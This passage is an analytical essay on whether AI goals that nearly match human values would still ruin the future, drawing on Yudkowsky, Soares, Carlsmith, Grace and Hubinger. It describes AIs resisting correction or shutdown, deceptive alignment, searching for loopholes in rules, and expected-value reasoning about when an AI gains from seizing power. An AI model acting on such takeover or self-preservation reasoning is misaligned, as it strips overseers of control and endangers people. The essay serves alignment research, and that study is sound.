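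An invented example shows why this caution is reasonable. Suppose past experience suggests that 1 in 10,000 near-miss goals is ruinous, but there's a 5% chance that it is a poor guide to powerful systems, in which case the share is 20%. The overall chance that a near-miss goal is ruinous is then about 1%, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

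However, this version of the argument uses probabilities. Wentworth also conceded that proof isn't always necessary and that reasoning from strong enough priors would be acceptable. A single ruinous goal is then not enough to make the argument, since that goal might be too unlikely to worry about. Checking whether a design meets a requirement such as "less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin" takes a probability distribution over near misses, though a design can fail the requirement even if the vast majority of near misses are harmless.

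Another LessWrong commenter proposed the much stricter requirement that a learned utility function have no errors anywhere to be safe to maximize, because a powerful AI could eventually find even a single error far from the training data. The 2e bound shows that this is too strict, since errors that are small everywhere can cause only a small loss.

Shah wondered whether Wentworth was really predicting that people are almost certainly doomed if they don't verify their designs, and wanted to hear the reasons. The prediction would require something like the almost-all reading, with a distribution over the goals of AIs that people deploy without verification. The lack of a guarantee isn't a reason to believe it, because an unverified bridge may still stand.

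### Does training get close enough for a near miss?

The forecast that a nearly aligned superintelligence would almost certainly ruin the future needs the almost-all reading to hold for the distribution of goals that training produces. Yudkowsky might seem to make this forecast in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he describes an AI that "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", meaning what people would want after ideal reflection. He calls such an AI a Sovereign, because people could safely let it run the galaxies even if they couldn't correct it. The alternative is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it but doesn't share our exact values.

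Yudkowsky uses "exactly" to describe what a Sovereign would be like, without claiming that every goal short of that is ruinous. He rejects the plan to build one because he thinks human values are far too complicated to get right on the first try. Near the start of the essay, he also says he isn't asking for exact human values. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out a vital task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

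Yudkowsky puts the probability that AI built with current methods will kill everyone close to 1, mostly because he expects the AI's goals to land far from ours. Natural selection optimized humans to pass on their genes, but humans didn't end up wanting that and invented contraception. *AGI Ruin* also argues that developers don't know how to make a system care about particular things in the world, rather than about its reward or the data it receives. An AI that cared only about its reward might kill everyone and keep control of the reward signal forever. Such a goal could produce excellent behaviour in training, but it leaves out nearly everything people value.

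Yudkowsky comes close to an argument from near misses in one passage. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn a flawed version of what they want. He writes that maximizing this version would kill the raters. He identifies a process that produces the errors, as the almost-all reading requires, but he asserts the result without estimating how large the errors are or how much value a strong search would lose. The experiments with reward models found that optimizing learned scores can reduce quality, which is a much weaker result.

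Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes their prediction that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They also write that most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people. These claims are about nearly all AIs, weighted by how often such methods would produce them, but they cover every goal that training might produce, whether close to human values or far from them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists a similar premise, which also doesn't mention near misses, that a superintelligence will "almost surely" want something that destroys us as a side effect.

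In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on fragility because current technology is too poor to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He expects an AI that gets some parts of human value roughly right in training, but whose highest-ranked outcomes outside training are very different from what its developers hoped for.

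Whether this counts as a near miss depends on the measure of closeness, because the average error in training might be small even though the largest error elsewhere is enormous. If closeness means doing well in training, Yudkowsky seems to hold the almost-all reading, with training supplying the distribution. But his argument is about faraway goals if a close goal has to be nearly right about every outcome.

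### Barely missing the target

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, discusses a clear near miss. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the 2009 example of a mind that has every human value except a desire for novelty. They don't consider such a mind plausible, because they argue that engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

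Later in the same article, they write that "barely missing the target is likely to result in a catastrophically bad outcome". This claim is stronger than the existential reading, since "likely" suggests that more than half of near misses are catastrophic. The target is caring about people in the right way, and they support the claim with examples of caring in the wrong way. An AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes.

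These examples make it plausible that many kinds of caring would go wrong, but they don't show what share would. A list of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely each one is, and training might make some kinds of caring far more common than others. Some of the examples also seem to fall short of near-total loss. Being stuck with the values of the 2020s would be frustrating, but few people would trade that future for a 2% chance of the best one and a 98% chance of extinction.

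A stronger part of the article distinguishes between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only a distorted part of them. In the first case, the AI might satisfy its other wants with few resources and then give people what they want. In the second, it might preserve people but alter them to suit its other preferences, much as people might preserve nature but remove parasites that cause agony. So even if weighting errors are mostly harmless, we can't assume that weighting is the only error in the values of an AI that has some humanlike ones.

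Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the universal reading in a footnote in the supplement, where they deny that an AI's values must be impossibly perfect. They think people could in principle build an AI that is motivated to do what they mean, without first listing and weighing every human desire, but they don't expect current methods to produce one.

A formula shows how much of the forecast depends on near misses. Let n be the chance that training produces a near-miss goal, let f be the share of near misses that are ruinous, and suppose every other goal is ruinous. The chance of ruin is then

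1 − n(1 − f).

| Chance of landing close (n) | Ruin if no near miss is ruinous | Ruin if half are | Ruin if 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 99.1% |

If training usually gets close to the intended goal, the outcome depends almost entirely on f, the share of near misses that are catastrophic, but f hardly matters if training almost never gets close. The disagreement about the 2025 book is therefore mostly about n, how often training gets close.

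Carlsmith gives a reason to think n might not be tiny. Developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping their behaviour. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of reproductive fitness for natural selection to make them care about. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI motivations will be quite alien. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often settle for showing that an AI's good behaviour won't extend perfectly to every situation. To predict a catastrophe, they have to argue that the behaviour will fail dangerously in situations the AI will actually face.

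Hanson objects that the book's argument would also imply that our human descendants' lives will have no value, since selection and cultural change will reshape them in unpredictable ways too. One of the book's authors replied that random changes to an engine's blueprint would certainly make the engine fail, but changes by a knowledgeable engineer with good intentions might not.

The reply comes close to saying that nearly all *random* changes are ruinous, which is the almost-all reading with its distribution specified. Hanson asked whether knowledgeable changes are easier to make to humans than to AIs. His question is a good one because AI training isn't a series of random changes. Developers choose data and rewards to get good behaviour, although they understand the results far less well than an engineer understands an engine.

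### A goal that only looks close

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised the objection to Grace that an AI might only pretend to share its developers' goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment. He thought Grace's optimism mostly holds for an AI that sincerely pursues a proxy for the intended goal, but not for a deceptive one, whose goal "could be totally off".

The argument from deceptive AIs assumes that training produces such AIs reasonably often and that most of their goals would be ruinous. The relevant goals are those that would give an AI a reason to pretend, which could include nearly any goal that reaches far into the future. The argument would still work if every near-miss goal led to a wonderful outcome.

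But a goal doesn't move away from human values merely because nothing holds it there. If an AI already has a nearly correct goal when it starts to deceive its developers, it would have a reason to protect that goal from further training, so the goal might stay about as close to human values. Hubinger also warns that an AI with a proxy goal might become deceptive only after people deploy it, perhaps because a rival AI manipulates what it sees. In both cases, what the AI does with its power depends on how fragile value is to that near miss.

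### Three roles in a takeover

In his 2024 notes on fragility, Carlsmith separates the question of what an AI would do after taking over the world from the question of whether it would try to take over. Fragility bears most directly on the first question. If the AI has a near-miss goal and optimizes the future extremely hard, the almost-all reading implies that people would lose nearly everything they value.

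The usual argument for an easy takeover requires an AI with some long-term ambition and many easy routes to power, but it doesn't require human value to be fragile. Suppose an AI gives its own ideal future a score of 1 and a future run by people a score of 0.99. If it's virtually certain to succeed and can do so without breaking any rule it cares about, it has a reason to take over for the extra 0.01. Carlsmith points out that this applies even to an AI with exactly the right long-term values. A Sovereign would also take control, unless it objected to ruling over people as such.

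When a takeover is difficult, the AI faces a serious chance of failure. Let h be the score it gives a future run by people. If a successful takeover scores 1, a failed attempt scores 0, and the AI has no other objections to trying, it gains on average from an attempt whose chance of success is greater than h. That chance must be above 99% if h = 0.99, but only above 1% if h = 0.01.

Fragility matters here because it could make the future that people want nearly worthless to the AI. The relevant loss is the AI's, over the distribution of futures that people might create. That loss doesn't have to be near total for an attempt to be worthwhile. If h is 0.4, a 50% chance of success is enough. The AI's loss could also be very different from ours, just as the losses of negative and classical utilitarians differ.

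An AI that needs allies has less to gain. If it must share the world equally with nine others, and values resources in proportion to how much it gets, success is worth 0.1. With h = 0.05, its chance of success must then exceed 50% instead of 5%. Carlsmith suggests that people could raise h by credibly promising AIs a share of the future. This works best for an AI with modest wants. An AI that cares only about the next few years may not mind what people later do with the galaxies, so h could be high without any promise.

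### Worse than an empty universe

A universe of paperclips contains no suffering, but a near-miss goal often involves people or other minds, and an AI pursuing that goal might treat them very badly. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that a slightly misaligned AI could therefore cause far more suffering than one with a completely alien goal.

Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are of this kind. An AI might satisfy people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their kinder ones, and fill the world with cruelty. Or it might copy everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the simulation becomes a permanent dictator. The language model with the flipped reward is a small, real example of how getting close can make an error worse. Its reward accurately measured what people disliked only because the researchers had first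 measured what people liked.

Suppose 999 in 1,000 near misses lead to a future worth 0.9, and the last one leads to a future of extreme suffering worth −M. As before, the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0. The expected value is

0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × M.

If the terrible future is as bad as the best future is good, M = 1 and the expected value is about 0.9. If M = 1,000, the expected value is about −0.1, which is worse than extinction. Someone with M = 1,000 would choose certain extinction over a 99.8% chance of the best future and a 0.2% chance of the terrible one. For them, progress that turns a paperclip maximizer into a random near miss lowers the expected value, even though 99.9% of near misses are excellent.

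Near misses can therefore be a bad bet even if the almost-all reading is completely false. This argument needs a severe version of the existential reading and an estimate of how likely the worst goals are. If the chance of those goals were one in a billion, they would lower the expected value by only a millionth, even with M = 1,000. Whether near misses are a bad bet also depends on a moral judgement about M, and people differ enormously on that.

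One LessWrong commenter thought it was unreasonable that nobody was working full time on avoiding outcomes far worse than extinction. The commenter argued that building an AI that only follows instructions wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't reliably stop people from later launching a Sovereign with a badly chosen goal.

### Correcting the error in time

In the reply about ongoing correction, Grace disputes whether the errors would last long enough to matter, not what would happen if a strong optimizer pursued a near-miss goal. In a toy model, AI systems start with 1% of the influence over the world, and their share doubles every year, so they have all of it after about 6.6 years. By then, about 1% of the original error in their goals remains if people halve it every year, and 22% remains if they halve it only every three years. Correction therefore affects how large an error becomes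 permanent, and the three readings still apply to whatever error remains.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, also from the book's supplement, argues that AIs will resist this process. An AI whose goal is slightly wrong is less likely to achieve that goal if people change it, so it has a reason to prevent the change and to look for loopholes in the safeguards.

Developers might instead fix their methods on weaker systems, which can't resist well. *AGI Ruin* warns that many problems may not show up in those systems. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs start to deceive their developers, though he bases this only on the assumption that deception is a typical problem. Collier, a critic of the 2025 book, suspected in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress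 gives people more than one try. If each generation of AI closely resembles the last, experience with earlier ones should be useful. But even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system that could take over, and a fatal mistake with that one would leave no chance to learn from it.

### Refusing to seize power

Byrnes suggests an AI that respects people's wish to stay in control, and such an AI would not resist correction. Carlsmith develops a similar idea. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless future under extreme optimization. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this leaves more room for error.

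His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI might still refuse to lie in every case that matters, because it only has to recognize lies well enough to reject them, much as an image classifier separates photos of cats from other photos. Searching for the most schmonest possible action would be more like searching for the image that the classifier scores as most catlike, which can be a very strange picture.

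This comparison is reassuring only if the AI doesn't search for mistakes in its own rule. Suppose a rule against seizing power wrongly permits 1% of dangerous plans, independently of each other. If the AI considers one such plan, the chance that the rule permits it is 1%. If it checks 1,000, it will almost certainly find one that the rule permits. Limiting the AI to ten dangerous plans would reduce the chance to just under 10%. This problem is one reason Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict the options available to powerful AIs.

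Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He thinks a generally capable AI will tend to resist being shut down, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. He compares training an AI to accept correction with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training, but he expects the exception not to hold on unfamiliar problems.

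Carlsmith replies that the case for fragile corrigibility is missing. Someone would have to argue that if one set of rules keeps an AI safe, a slightly different set that produces the same behaviour in training would *probably* lead to a dangerous grab for power. This claim needs a distribution over rules, just as the almost-all reading needs one over goals, and an argument that human value is fragile doesn't supply one over rules.

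### Searching less hard

Mild optimization keeps the AI's goal the same but makes the AI pursue it less hard. One commenter on Grace's post observed that even if human value is extremely sensitive to small changes in a concept, the future could still go well if no AI pushes the concept to its limit. The commenter added that a hard maximizer might cause trouble even with a fairly robust goal, for instance by trying to achieve human values itself instead of helping people achieve them.

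Carlsmith wonders whether people would want a less optimized future, since it sounds worse by their own standards. That worry is fair if their goals are exactly right, but someone whose goal may be a near miss has a good reason to optimize less. In the two-good example, a maximizer that ignored one good kept none of the value, while a quantilizer with the same goal kept some.

The reply also has to cover other developers. Yudkowsky argues that a cautious AI doesn't stop someone else from building a reckless one, and *AGI Ruin* assumes that five more groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If each of the six builds an AI with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 74%. That chance falls to 20% if a safe AI from the first group would prevent the other five attempts.
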